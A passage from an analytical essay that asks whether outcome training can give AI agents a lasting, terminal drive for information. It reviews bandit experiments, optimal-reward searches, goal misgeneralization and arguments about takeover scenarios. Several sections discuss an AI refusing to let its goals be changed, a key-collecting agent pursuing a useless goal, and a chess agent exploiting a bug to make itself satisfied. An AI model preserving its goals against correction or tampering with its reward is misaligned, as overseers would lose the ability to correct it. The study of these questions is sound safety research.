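In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on five-armed bandits with the ordinary payouts as the reward, and got a less encouraging result. Training raised the average reward of the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, from 0.55 to 0.81 per pull over the first 50 pulls. But it also made the model greedier. The model chose the arm with the best record so far 78% of the time, up from 49% before training.

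In about 5% of test runs, the trained model had permanently stopped choosing the best arm by the halfway point, which the untrained model never did. UCB, a standard algorithm designed to explore, failed this way at the same rate, so the failure isn't a severe one. Part of the reason may be that the model was trained on runs of 50 pulls but tested on runs of 300. As with the levers, it makes sense to stop exploring sooner when there is less time left to use what you learn.

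In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that training on reward could also increase exploration, but not by enough. Their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried about 40% of the arms on a ten-armed bandit, and training raised this by 12 percentage points. By halfway through training, the figure had fallen and then risen again, perhaps because the model had to learn to use information before collecting it was worthwhile. When Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each arm the model hadn't tried before, it tried about 70% of the arms and lost less reward to bad choices. The intrinsic reward produced exploration that the task reward alone had not, even though exploring would have earned the model more task reward.

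These were small models on artificial problems, and current models are far more capable. The results are still evidence against the idea that outcome training reliably makes agents seek information. It strengthens whatever behavior led to reward in the attempts the agent made, which can increase or reduce exploration depending on the task and the starting model.

### After the answer has no more use

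Outcome training can therefore teach an agent to seek information without any intrinsic reward. The eleven-arm experiment shows this in a small network, and LaMer shows it a little less directly in a language model. These results support the second premise of the takeover argument where it concerns information, provided that the information leads to reward within the period for which training gives credit, and that the agent's early behaviour is varied enough to discover this. None of these experiments tested whether agents also learn to seek influence.

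They provide almost no evidence that any of the agents value information for itself. If anything, the theory suggests that they don't. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent responds only to expected reward, so information that doesn't lead to reward is worth nothing to it. But this describes only the ideal result of training, and, as with the repair agent, rewards may not show what an agent wants.

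The lever machine shows when this happens. Imagine an agent that values each bit of information at 0.03 of reward. The unknown lever is then worth an extra 0.029 to it, which is too little to offset the loss of 0.04 with two pulls or 0.2 with one. With three or more pulls, it would try the lever even without this bonus. It therefore makes the same choices as an agent that wants only reward, so training on these machines can't distinguish between them.

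An agent that values each bit of information as much as a full unit of reward would try the lever even if it had only one pull, and would lose 0.2 on average. Training on single pulls would discourage this, but training only on machines with three or more pulls would not, because valuing information this highly never lowers the agent's reward on those machines.

Offering these agents information after they finish their work, as in the test for terminal curiosity, would help, but PAPRIKA and LaMer both end the task as soon as the model succeeds.

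## How a useful means could become an end in itself

Experiments published in 2009 and 2010 provide the best support for the idea that selecting for outcomes can produce a liking for the means. Researchers searched for the reward that would make a simple agent most successful at a task, and the most effective reward was often for something other than success.

### Searching for the best reward

The experiments have two layers. In the inner layer, an agent learns by reinforcement learning over a lifetime of thousands of steps, using some reward function r. In the outer layer, a program tries many reward functions and scores each one by how well its agents do on a separate measure called fitness, which stands for reproductive success in animals. The winner is

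r* = the reward function r with the highest average fitness

where the average is over many lifetimes in varied environments. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this the optimal reward function. One candidate is a reward for fitness itself, so the winner can't do worse than that. The experiments tested whether anything could do better.

In one of them, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Fitness went up by 1 on every step the agent wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed in the reward they gave for each combination of hunger and thirst.

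Water was useful in this world only because it allowed the agent to eat, but every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst itself. The overall winner gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Much larger penalties were worse, because the agent then drank so often that it had too little time to eat.

In a second experiment, boxes contained food that escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant for a hungry agent than doing anything else. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they were already opening boxes when the food arrived. Agents with the best reward based on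 eating alone still had to learn then that boxes led to food.

### The forgetful bird

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, ran an experiment closer to curiosity. A simulated bird lives in a maze of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it.

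The bird learns a model of the maze from experience and uses it to plan. But the model assumes that the future depends only on what the bird observes now, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has just checked. Its reward is

β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second part is 0 for repeating the previous step's action in the same place, 0.5 if two steps have passed, and 0.9 if ten have. The outer search chose the two weights.

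| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (neglected actions) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating typically found one worm and then got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before, and the next worm never appears there. Under the winning reward, an action the bird hadn't tried for ten steps was worth about 0.89, six times as much as a worm.

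Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put the same bird in the same maze for 200,000 steps and compared it with a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked. Without a bonus, the bird with a memory ate a worm every 8.7 steps. The forgetful bird with the winning reward ate one every 13.4 steps, and a bird that moved at random ate one every 167 steps.

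The bird with a memory has instrumental curiosity, because it visits unchecked corridors to find the worm. The forgetful bird behaves similarly because its reward favours neglected actions. If both learned that the maze would never contain another worm, the bird with a memory would have no reason to keep looking, but the forgetful bird would keep visiting the corridors.

This is a fairly clear case of selection for an outcome producing a terminal value. The bird consults its reward whenever it plans, so the reward is what it is trying to get, which isn't true of many other agents. But the researchers had already decided that neglected actions might be worth rewarding, and the search only had to find how large the reward should be. The result doesn't show that a preference for exploring would arise if nobody had suggested it.

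### Why the winners reward more than success

Sorg and colleagues argue that the extra rewards make up for an agent's limitations. They tested this in a version of the maze where the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. Reaching and eating the worm took at most eight steps. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, and one that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for worms. For birds between these extremes, the bonus for neglected actions helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

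They conjecture that an agent without any such limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom the 2010 evolutionary paper quotes, argue similarly that if people fully understood how the world works, in evolutionary terms it would be best for them to want only descendants. Because people don't, it helps them to want food and sex as well.

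This counts somewhat against the takeover stories, since the AIs in them plan very well and should have less need for built-in curiosity. Byrnes nevertheless thinks a powerful AI needs curiosity, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky object that a capable AI could seek information simply because it is useful.

The taste that makes up for a limitation can also be the opposite of curiosity. In another of Sorg and colleagues' mazes, there is a dark room covering two squares that the bird can't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The search could choose how much to reward three things, and the winner had these weights:

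- 0.267 for eating
- −0.963 for being somewhere the bird's model predicts badly
- 0.047 for actions it had rarely tried

With this reward, the bird took the long way around the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138 and close to the estimated maximum of 0.0903. The small bonus for rarely tried actions led the bird to learn about the rest of the maze, but the much larger penalty kept it away from what it couldn't understand. The same weights worked well in a different maze, where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm.

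Selection for success can produce either a liking or a dislike for the unknown, depending on what the agent is bad at, so these experiments don't show that it generally produces curious agents.

### Learning the reward

Trying every reward function is feasible only when there are a few numbers to choose. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this with a method that gradually improves the reward while the agent is learning. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and made the reward function itself a neural network, which receives the agent's whole history as its input. Their method works as follows:

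1. Start a new lifetime with a new task and a policy with random weights.
2. Train the policy for several updates, using only the reward that the network produces.
3. Calculate how a small change to the reward network would have changed those updates, and so the task reward over the rest of the lifetime. Adjust the network to increase that task reward.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the lifetime ends, then discard the policy and keep the reward network.

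They tested this in a set of rooms with an invisible goal. The goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts, but moves before the next lifetime. A good reward therefore has to encourage the policy to explore new places until it finds the goal, and then to keep returning to it.

Zheng and colleagues expected an information-seeking reward to emerge by itself if it was useful for the task, and their experiments supported this. This result is more impressive than the bird's because nobody gave the network a formula for novelty, so it had to infer from the history which places were new.

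But training favoured a reward network that encouraged exploration only while it helped, and exploration stopped helping once the agent had found the goal. The bird's reward consisted of two fixed weights and a simple formula, so it couldn't distinguish exploration that helped from exploration that didn't. A large neural network can represent many more exceptions, so if its training tasks regularly include information that isn't worth having, it can learn not to seek that information.

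Zheng and colleagues also describe a reward as storing "what" an agent should strive to do, and a policy as storing "how" to do it. They found that the learned rewards still worked when they changed how the environment responded or used a different kind of learning agent, whereas policies carried over less well. Their method could pass on only the reward, since every lifetime began with a random policy. Animals are in a somewhat similar position because they inherit some drives and instincts but must learn most details of their surroundings.

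### Do animals pay for useless information?

Animals seem to value exploration for its own sake. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without reward.

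The rats endured pain or missed food, but what they learned may have been useful. As far as a rat can know, a new place might contain better food or a way out. The window is a better example of seeking knowledge for its own sake, because it's hard to see what a caged monkey could do with the view.

Most psychologists came to reject another explanation, close to what the takeover stories assume about AI, in which animals first explore to find food and exploring then becomes rewarding because it has so often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such an association. And something that is rewarding only because it predicts food normally loses its appeal when the food stops coming, but animals keep wanting to explore.

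The animal evidence therefore supports the idea that evolution built in a drive to explore. It gives much less support to the idea that an individual comes to value exploring because it has been useful in its own life. Learned rewards fade, which suggests that an ordinary means often stops being attractive once it no longer works.

A neural network that acquired a liking for information during training might not lose it in this way, because its weights normally stop changing when training ends. The liking could persist through any number of tasks where information was useless.

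### A test for a terminal drive

A direct test for a terminal drive is whether an agent gives up reward for information that cannot help it. The two-lever machine suits this test if the agent has exactly one pull and knows that no other task will follow. The unknown lever, which gives a reward of 1 either every time or never, still gives 0.4 on average, and pulling it provides 0.97 bits of information.

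If the safe lever also gives a reward of 0.4, an agent that values only reward has no preference. If the safe lever gives 0.45, that agent should choose it. An agent that still pulls the unknown lever is giving up 0.05 of reward, apparently to find out what kind of lever it is. Raising the safe lever's reward until the agent switches to it shows how much the information is worth to the agent. An agent that values one bit of information at 0.03 would switch at about 0.43.

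The agent could also prefer the unknown lever because it likes gambling. We can test this by replacing the unknown lever with one that the agent knows gives a reward of 1 on a random 40% of pulls. The gamble and the surprise are the same, but the agent learns nothing new about the machine. If the agent will give up more reward to pull the unknown lever than to pull the random one, it has a preference for information.

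A habit is harder to rule out, because an agent trained on longer games may have learned to begin with the unknown lever. Including single pulls in its training would help, as would offering the information in an unfamiliar form, such as a sealed answer that it has to work to open. If the agent gave up reward for information in many different situations, that would be good evidence of a drive, and much stronger evidence than if it did so only at the levers.

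### Training has no separate place for a reward

Evolution and the outer searches changed a reward function, which the agent then used to learn, whereas outcome training adjusts the policy directly. The designers' reward affects how the weights change, but the finished network need not contain any part that evaluates outcomes. If reading error logs leads to working repairs, training can strengthen the habit of reading them without creating a desire to know what they contain.

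This difference considerably weakens the analogy with evolution. The analogy still partly holds, because a network could develop something that plays the same role as a reward.

One candidate is the value function, which some reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a repair, and usually finishes ten steps after reading the right file. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of having read the file is about 0.90, even though reading it earns no reward. An agent that plans a few steps ahead and uses its value function to evaluate the results would therefore aim to read the file.

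*Reward Function Design* explains that training makes the value function approximate the true reward, but that the two differ in situations unlike those in training. If every file the agent read in training was useful, its value function may also give a high score to reading a useless one. The agent would then pursue information for no further purpose until more training corrected the estimate. This mechanism is plausible in agents that plan with a value function, but some methods for training language models don't use one.

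A language-model agent could also have goals in its weights and work out how to achieve them during each task. Its weights carry over from one task to the next, much as the reward network carried over between lifetimes in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. But the weights can also hold a lot of knowledge about how to achieve those goals, including detailed knowledge of when a file is worth reading. An agent that learns in training how to use information has less need for a general taste for it.

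A drive may have an advantage because reasoning takes time. Suppose that an agent needs three steps to work out whether a file is worth reading and always gets this right, while reading a useless file wastes five steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always reasons first loses about 3% of its return on every task, while one that simply reads loses about 5%, but only on tasks where the file is useless. Reading without reasoning therefore gives a higher average return unless the file is useless in over 60% of tasks.

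If the file were useless in only 2% of tasks, always reading it would lower the average return by 0.1%, so training would put very little pressure on the agent to stop. This helps explain how pointless reading could persist, and supports the argument in *AI 2027* that training could remove the reasoning about why information is useful.

However, the calculation doesn't distinguish a drive from a habit, since an agent that opened every file automatically would earn the same. Varied training might favour something more flexible. If files are sometimes locked, missing or misleadingly named, a fixed routine will often fail, and an agent that can aim to find out what it needs to know will do better. But this only explains why the agent would seek information flexibly during a task, and it could still lose interest afterwards.

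### Ngo on power as a final goal

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance, argues that the interest could last. In *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), he distinguishes two reasons an AI might seek power: as an instrumental goal, to achieve something else, or as a final goal (also called a terminal value). He notes that most of the debate has been about the instrumental kind, but considers the other important too.

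Ngo argues that an agent that has always earned reward by accumulating resources across many training tasks might learn the goal of getting as many resources as possible, instead of only what a task requires. He expects an agent's goals to be made up of the concepts it uses to understand the world. If its concept of a resource applies far outside the training tasks, a goal involving resources could too.

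Ngo's main examples are power and resources, but Kokotajlo puts knowledge in the same group of generally useful goals, and much the same argument holds for each. An agent that learned to look for information in software, science and games might form a general concept of finding things out, and learn to favour it wherever it applies.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make this argument about advanced AI trained with human feedback. They expect a policy to be more likely to learn a goal the more consistently pursuing it correlates with reward. More varied training breaks many accidental correlations. If useful files happened to have blue icons in one set of tasks, for example, adding tasks with other icons would make a preference for blue less useful. But adding tasks doesn't necessarily break the correlation between gaining information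 and reward, because information is useful for most tasks.

This is the strongest part of the argument, since the usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal is more varied training. Here, that training would have to include many tasks in which gathering more information wastes time and makes the agent do worse.

The connection with reward also doesn't have to be perfect. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn a broad goal with narrow exceptions for cases where pursuing it isn't rewarded. They also think training may favour goals with fewer restrictions if these are simpler to represent. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, which suggests it had learned something more general than following English instructions.

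But the same example shows that a broad goal can be one the developers wanted. The goal "find out whatever helps with the task" also applies very broadly, and it fits the training rewards better than "find out as much as possible". It is unclear which of these goals is simpler for a neural network to represent. The argument makes a terminal interest in knowledge a reasonable possibility, but doesn't show it to be the likely result.

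Ngo is cautious about how goal-directed advanced AI will be. He lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed, including planning, sensitivity to large-scale effects, and flexibility when circumstances change. He argues that training has to select for these abilities, and that they won't appear just because a system becomes more intelligent. A system trained mainly to answer questions might have few goals, even if it knew a great deal. But an AI that wanted power for its own sake could seek it without having many of the six abilities, because it wouldn't need to work out what power was good for. The same is presumably true of an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake.

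### The agent that kept collecting keys

An experiment provides direct evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent in a simple environment earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key on each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so another key was always worth having. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it still collected keys competently, although most of them had no box left to open.

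This is called goal misgeneralization. An agent with this problem remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent that wandered into walls when the number of keys changed would just be incompetent.

The result fits the argument about means and ends well. Training rewarded the agent only for opening boxes, not for picking up keys. But an agent that sought keys would have done about as well in training as one that sought to open boxes, so the reward did little to favor the second. More training levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because keys would have been scarce in those too.

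It is less clear that the agent valued the keys, since it may simply have learned to move towards any key it saw. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently chooses plans that lead to the ones it favours. On a strict reading, "consistently" includes cases where the outcome serves no further purpose, which would make the goal terminal. They leave open how far existing policies work like this, although researchers have found signs of planning in some networks.

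Further training might correct the agent, but perhaps not before it has done some damage. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent, studied by Shah and colleagues in 2022, that kept learning while in use. It had learned to chop down trees, and it cut down all of them before it could learn to leave some standing so that more would grow.

Making an agent more capable may not correct this either. Ngo and colleagues imagine a policy with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates them. Better predictions would make the policy less clumsy, but if the second part overvalued keys, they would also make the policy better at getting keys.

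These environments are small and artificial, and keys are objects, not knowledge. They show that outcome training can produce an agent that pursues a means past the point where it helps, as the takeover argument requires, but not how often this happens in larger systems trained on many kinds of task. A closer test would train an agent to solve mysteries in which every clue matters, then give it one where it already has the answer but hasn't read most of the clues. Reading more clues should reduce its reward, so that an agent trying only to solve the mystery would stop.

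## The case that a capable AI needs no curiosity

In a 2023 blog post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares argues that an AI could learn as much as a curious person does without being curious itself. He expects a capable AI to act roughly like a detective who stops reading clues once the mystery is solved. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

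Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly answering optimists who think a superintelligent AI would have to be curious and would therefore share something people care about. They expect such an AI to be dangerous with or without curiosity. If they are right, an AI might still go to great lengths to learn things, but it would want the knowledge for some other purpose.

### From investigation to indifference

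Their argument has four steps:

1. To achieve difficult goals, an AI has to investigate things it doesn't understand.
2. A love of discovery is one way to make a mind investigate, but calculating the value of information would also work.
3. An AI that already investigates whenever it is worthwhile would gain nothing, by its own standards, from coming to love discovery.
4. So an AI that starts without a love of discovery has no reason to add one.

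Soares points out that people use "curiosity" to mean the behaviour of investigating, the drive evolution used to produce that behaviour, and a pleasure they value for its own sake. Logically, an AI that needs the behaviour clearly doesn't have to share the drive or the pleasure. Similarly, an AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid stepping in front of a truck without fearing death, because it can work out that it couldn't deliver the coffee afterwards.

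Whether a calculation could replace curiosity is less clear when nobody can foresee what there is to find. Someone might notice an odd patch of dirt, dig for no reason, and discover buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people's instincts already reflect long experience of what is worth checking. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious and a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody wonders on waking why their hand is still attached to their wrist. An AI could study many cases in which curiosity led to something useful and estimate how often each kind of oddity matters.

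For example, suppose that one odd patch in 200 contains something worth 1,000 minutes of the AI's work. Digging is then worth 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 minutes on average, even though the AI doesn't know what any particular patch contains. It should dig if that takes two minutes and walk on if it takes ten. An AI with no records might have to dig up a few patches to learn how often they contain anything. That makes sense if it expects to pass many more, just as the unknown lever is worth trying when enough pulls remain.

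Human curiosity is also a rather poor guide to useful knowledge. People long accepted that Thor's anger caused lightning. The real explanation is far more useful, but students often find it boring because it involves difficult mathematics. Puzzle games can absorb people for hours without teaching them anything they need.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't take up curiosity just because curiosity feels good. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it would refuse, because it would then spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, which are all it cares about now. They think it would reject curiosity for the same reason. Similarly, people open car doors to get somewhere, and a drug that made opening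 them delightful wouldn't help anyone get there and might delay them by making them want to keep opening and closing the door.

An AI without a love of discovery could still explore on an enormous scale. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy, a billionth of its total, trying every plausible recipe once over a million years, and then eat the best cheesecake forever.

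### An AI that starts out curious

The argument is about whether an AI would choose to add a love of discovery. But an AI doesn't choose how training changes its weights, so training could give it this love even if it would not have chosen it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility. They write that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did. A footnote adds that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires concerning information. They also imagine an AI with 200 strange wants, one of which is for code that uses memory elegantly. This preference once helped with some other goal, and it stayed after the AI had outgrown that goal. If training can leave an AI with a lasting preference for elegant code, it could presumably do the same for information.

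Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely investigate through pure calculation, but they are noticeably more confident that it wouldn't have curiosity in its specifically human form. The takeover stories don't require the human form, though. Steinhardt's physics model only has to keep wanting more facts, whether or not it feels wonder or enjoys a puzzle. Their more confident claim therefore does little to rule those stories out.

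### Branwen on when curiosity emerges

A long comment under Soares's post asks what makes curiosity emerge at all. Its author is the essayist Gwern Branwen, who also published it on a personal website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Branwen's view is that training produces curiosity when curiosity increases reward, and otherwise doesn't. That requires several things:

- The environment holds surprises that no fixed behaviour can deal with, but it isn't so unpredictable that learning about it is useless.
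- The agent can turn what it learns into reward. Plants can't, and they are never curious.
- The agent lives long enough to repay the cost of learning. Young animals are more curious than old ones.
- The agent can remember what it discovers.

These conditions are close to the ones Rentschler and Roberts later tested. Branwen uses these conditions to argue that AI systems may need much less curiosity than animals. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing, because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain. Robot cats could all start with copies of one trained network and pool everything they experienced afterwards.

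The two-lever machine shows how much pooling results helps. Suppose 1,000 robots each get one pull, and the unknown lever is of the same kind for all of them. A robot on its own should choose the safe lever, because trying the unknown one loses an average of 0.2. But if the robots share their results, one can try the unknown lever first. The fleet loses an average of 0.2 on that pull and gains an average of 0.16 on each of the other 999, which comes to about 160 in total. Only one robot has to explore, and it could do so because it was ordered to.

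If the robots had to pull at the same moment, they could divide up the possibilities. The unknown lever has a 0.4 probability of paying, so about 400 robots would act as if certain it pays, and the rest as if certain it doesn't. Branwen compares agents like these to closed-minded fanatics, each committed to one theory until it succeeds or fails. No single robot would seem curious, but the fleet would learn whether the lever pays and could use that knowledge in the next round.

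An AI can also learn from exploration that people have already done. Branwen gives the example of the many years of video that must exist of people attempting idiotic stunts. Simulations can provide more experience without risk to anyone.

This argument is persuasive for facts that are the same for every agent, but less so for facts that are new each time. A coding agent can learn from pooled experience how to read an error log, but it still has to open today's log to find out what it contains. An agent with a long memory and a reward at the end of a long task can meet all of Branwen's conditions within that task.

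Branwen answers that such an agent may look curious without valuing information itself, because it has learned the best way to adapt. But, as with the Bayes-optimal agent, this applies only if training has fully succeeded.

### The cost of calculating

Calculating the value of information exactly can take an infeasible amount of computation. In the bandit problem with ten arms and 100 pulls, a planner would have to work out the best choice for each of about 3 × 10²² possible records of wins and losses. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for some bandit problems, but nobody has one for deciding which scientific papers to read. A mind with limited computing power needs a method that takes less computation, such as a liking for novelty.

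However, the shortcut doesn't have to be a liking. The network that Duan and colleagues trained on that bandit had no novelty bonus and didn't consider all those records, but it learned a way of choosing that took less computation and did about as well as the Gittins index. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of future AIs, which they think will probably investigate in a way that is neither human curiosity nor pure calculation.

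Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give a related explanation of why curiosity bonuses work. Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't take the value of information into account, and a bonus can make up for this. They also show how to design a bonus that doesn't change which behaviour is best in the end. It has the form

bonus = γφ(after) − φ(before)

where φ is a score for everything the agent has experienced so far. For instance, φ could be the number of different levers it has tried. With γ = 0.9, trying a first lever raises φ from 0 to 1 and earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the agent never tries another lever, each later pull earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. With discounting, these small penalties add up to exactly −0.9. The bonus works like a loan, because it encourages the agent to explore now and takes the reward back later.

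Lidayan and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which way of learning is best, and that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this. They tested the bonus on a machine with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The agent with the bonus tried more levers than an agent without one, and still ended up pulling the right lever every time. With a different bonus, given for varied choices, the agent kept leaving the right lever after finding it.

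In another of their experiments, a network had ten pulls on a two-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, so a single win was strong evidence of which arm was better. Without any bonus, the network at first tried both arms too often, and training gradually reduced this. Outcome training can therefore remove excessive exploration, at least when that exploration lowers the reward.

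These results suggest that a limited learner may need a push to explore the unknown even when the best final behaviour involves no liking for it. They don't guarantee that a real network will lose that liking. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, which would have less use for such a shortcut, but any superintelligence that people train would presumably start as a more limited system.

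### Byrnes on becoming capable

One reader of Soares's post agreed that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but asked how it would have become superintelligent. Steven Byrnes raises the same problem for the brain-like AI he studies. Such a system would start knowing nothing, so it couldn't work out that information was useful. Byrnes thinks it would need a curiosity drive early in training, which developers would write into its reward function.

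Byrnes also thinks they could probably switch the drive off later. By then, an AI that wanted to invent a better solar cell would look for surprises because it had learned from experience that this helps. People can do the same. Byrnes says he sometimes reads extremely boring books because they will help him do something he really wants to do, even though his curiosity pushes him away from them.

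In an online discussion, a commenter objected that circumstances change, and that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice and adjust its decisions. Byrnes replied with an analogy from chess. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays extremely well without a built-in drive to protect its queen, even though losing the queen is usually very bad. It can learn to protect the queen if that helps it win. Similarly, Byrnes argued, a smart enough AI could notice that it was failing to update its decisions and correct this.

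The analogy works well against the claim that the drive has to stay on, because AlphaZero shows that a program doesn't need a drive for every useful means. The analogy is still consistent with Byrnes's own view that an AI needs the drive at the start. AlphaZero began with little more than the rules, but even a game between two bad players sometimes ends in a win, so AlphaZero got useful feedback early, unlike an agent lost in a large maze. Its designers also built exploration into its search, by adding random noise and favouring moves that it had examined less often, so its success doesn't show that a program can start from nothing without help in exploring.

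Byrnes's argument is weaker for language models, because pretraining gives them a starting point. PAPRIKA and LaMer improved such models' exploration without a curiosity bonus.

An agent may keep what it learned from a curiosity reward after the reward is switched off. An AI trained in the way Byrnes describes might keep a drive to seek novelty long after it stopped needing one, unless further training removed it. Its developers would have caused this by rewarding curiosity directly, whereas in *AI 2027* the drive appears without anyone intending it.

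### Would a curious AI keep its curiosity?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, given the chance. This seems to conflict with their own example of an AI that wants titanium cubes and refuses to change its goal. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants knowledge should refuse to stop wanting it.

Formal work on agents that can rewrite themselves supports the cube example. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent won't rewrite its goals if it makes only changes that improve the future by its current goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened this result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In one of their models, the agent chooses at each step both what to do in the world and which goals to have at the next step. They concluded that being able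 to choose its goals is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the outcome by its current goals.

Other agents may give up their goals easily. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that makes it perfectly satisfied whatever happens. A curious AI that cared only about being satisfied might do the same, and would then have no reason to investigate anything except threats to its satisfaction.

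If an AI judges changes to itself by its current goals, whether it should keep its curiosity depends on whether curiosity is one of those goals or only a way of achieving them. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make cubes has 100 units of resources, each enough for one cube. It also has an impulse to investigate anything odd, which leads it to everything it needs to know but wastes 5 units on useless puzzles, so it makes 95 cubes. If it could learn the same things by calculating the value of information, and the calculation used 2 units, it would make 98 cubes and should replace the impulse. If the calculation used 8 units, it would make only 92 cubes and should keep the impulse.

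Now suppose that the AI also wants knowledge for its own sake. It scores outcomes as

√C + √K

where C is the amount it spends on cubes and K is the amount it spends on learning things that don't help with cubes. With 100 units, it does best by spending 50 on each, which scores about 14.1. If it gave up its love of knowledge, it would spend everything on cubes, and by its present standard this scores only √100 = 10. It should therefore refuse. An AI that wants only cubes, and scores outcomes as √C, should refuse to take up a love of knowledge for the same reason, because spending 50 units on learning would cut its score from 10 to about 7.1.

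An AI that values knowledge for its own sake might still replace a crude impulse towards novelty with calculation, if calculation would bring it more knowledge. It could then seem to have lost its curiosity, even though it had become better at pursuing knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same distinction in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another part of the supplement. They call curiosity "a proxy for value-of-information calculations" and think an AI may remove it unless the AI has come to value curiosity for itself. They leave out this condition in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, where they suggest that even an AI with something like human curiosity might decide to replace it. But such an AI seems the least likely to do so, because human curiosity, as they describe it elsewhere, includes valuing knowledge for its own sake.

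Even an AI that values knowledge wouldn't always protect that value. If people offered it 400 units of resources to give up its love of knowledge, it would expect a score of √400 = 20 by its present standard, and should accept. Everitt and colleagues exclude such bargains by assuming that the world doesn't react when an agent changes itself. An AI that cares about knowledge only until its current task ends has no reason to protect this interest beyond that task.

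Real systems may not separate means and ends this neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that someone who drives to a shop only for the groceries may feel attached to the route after the hundredth trip, and miss it after moving away. If an AI's interest in knowledge mixed means and ends in this way, small differences in its other preferences could determine whether it kept that interest.

How long a drive for knowledge could last in a takeover story depends on why the AI seeks knowledge. When Agent-4 designs its successor, it has a reason to pass on a love of knowledge if it values knowledge itself, but not if it merely has a habit of looking things up. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI systems can't yet redesign themselves at will.

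## Curiosity in today's language-model agents

An AI system's curiosity currently comes from its training. The fourth premise of the takeover argument is that a system's liking for information extends beyond its training tasks. Researchers have recently observed language-model agents in several situations relevant to this premise. In some, useful information was available that nobody had mentioned, and in others the agent had nothing to do.

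### Answers left in plain sight

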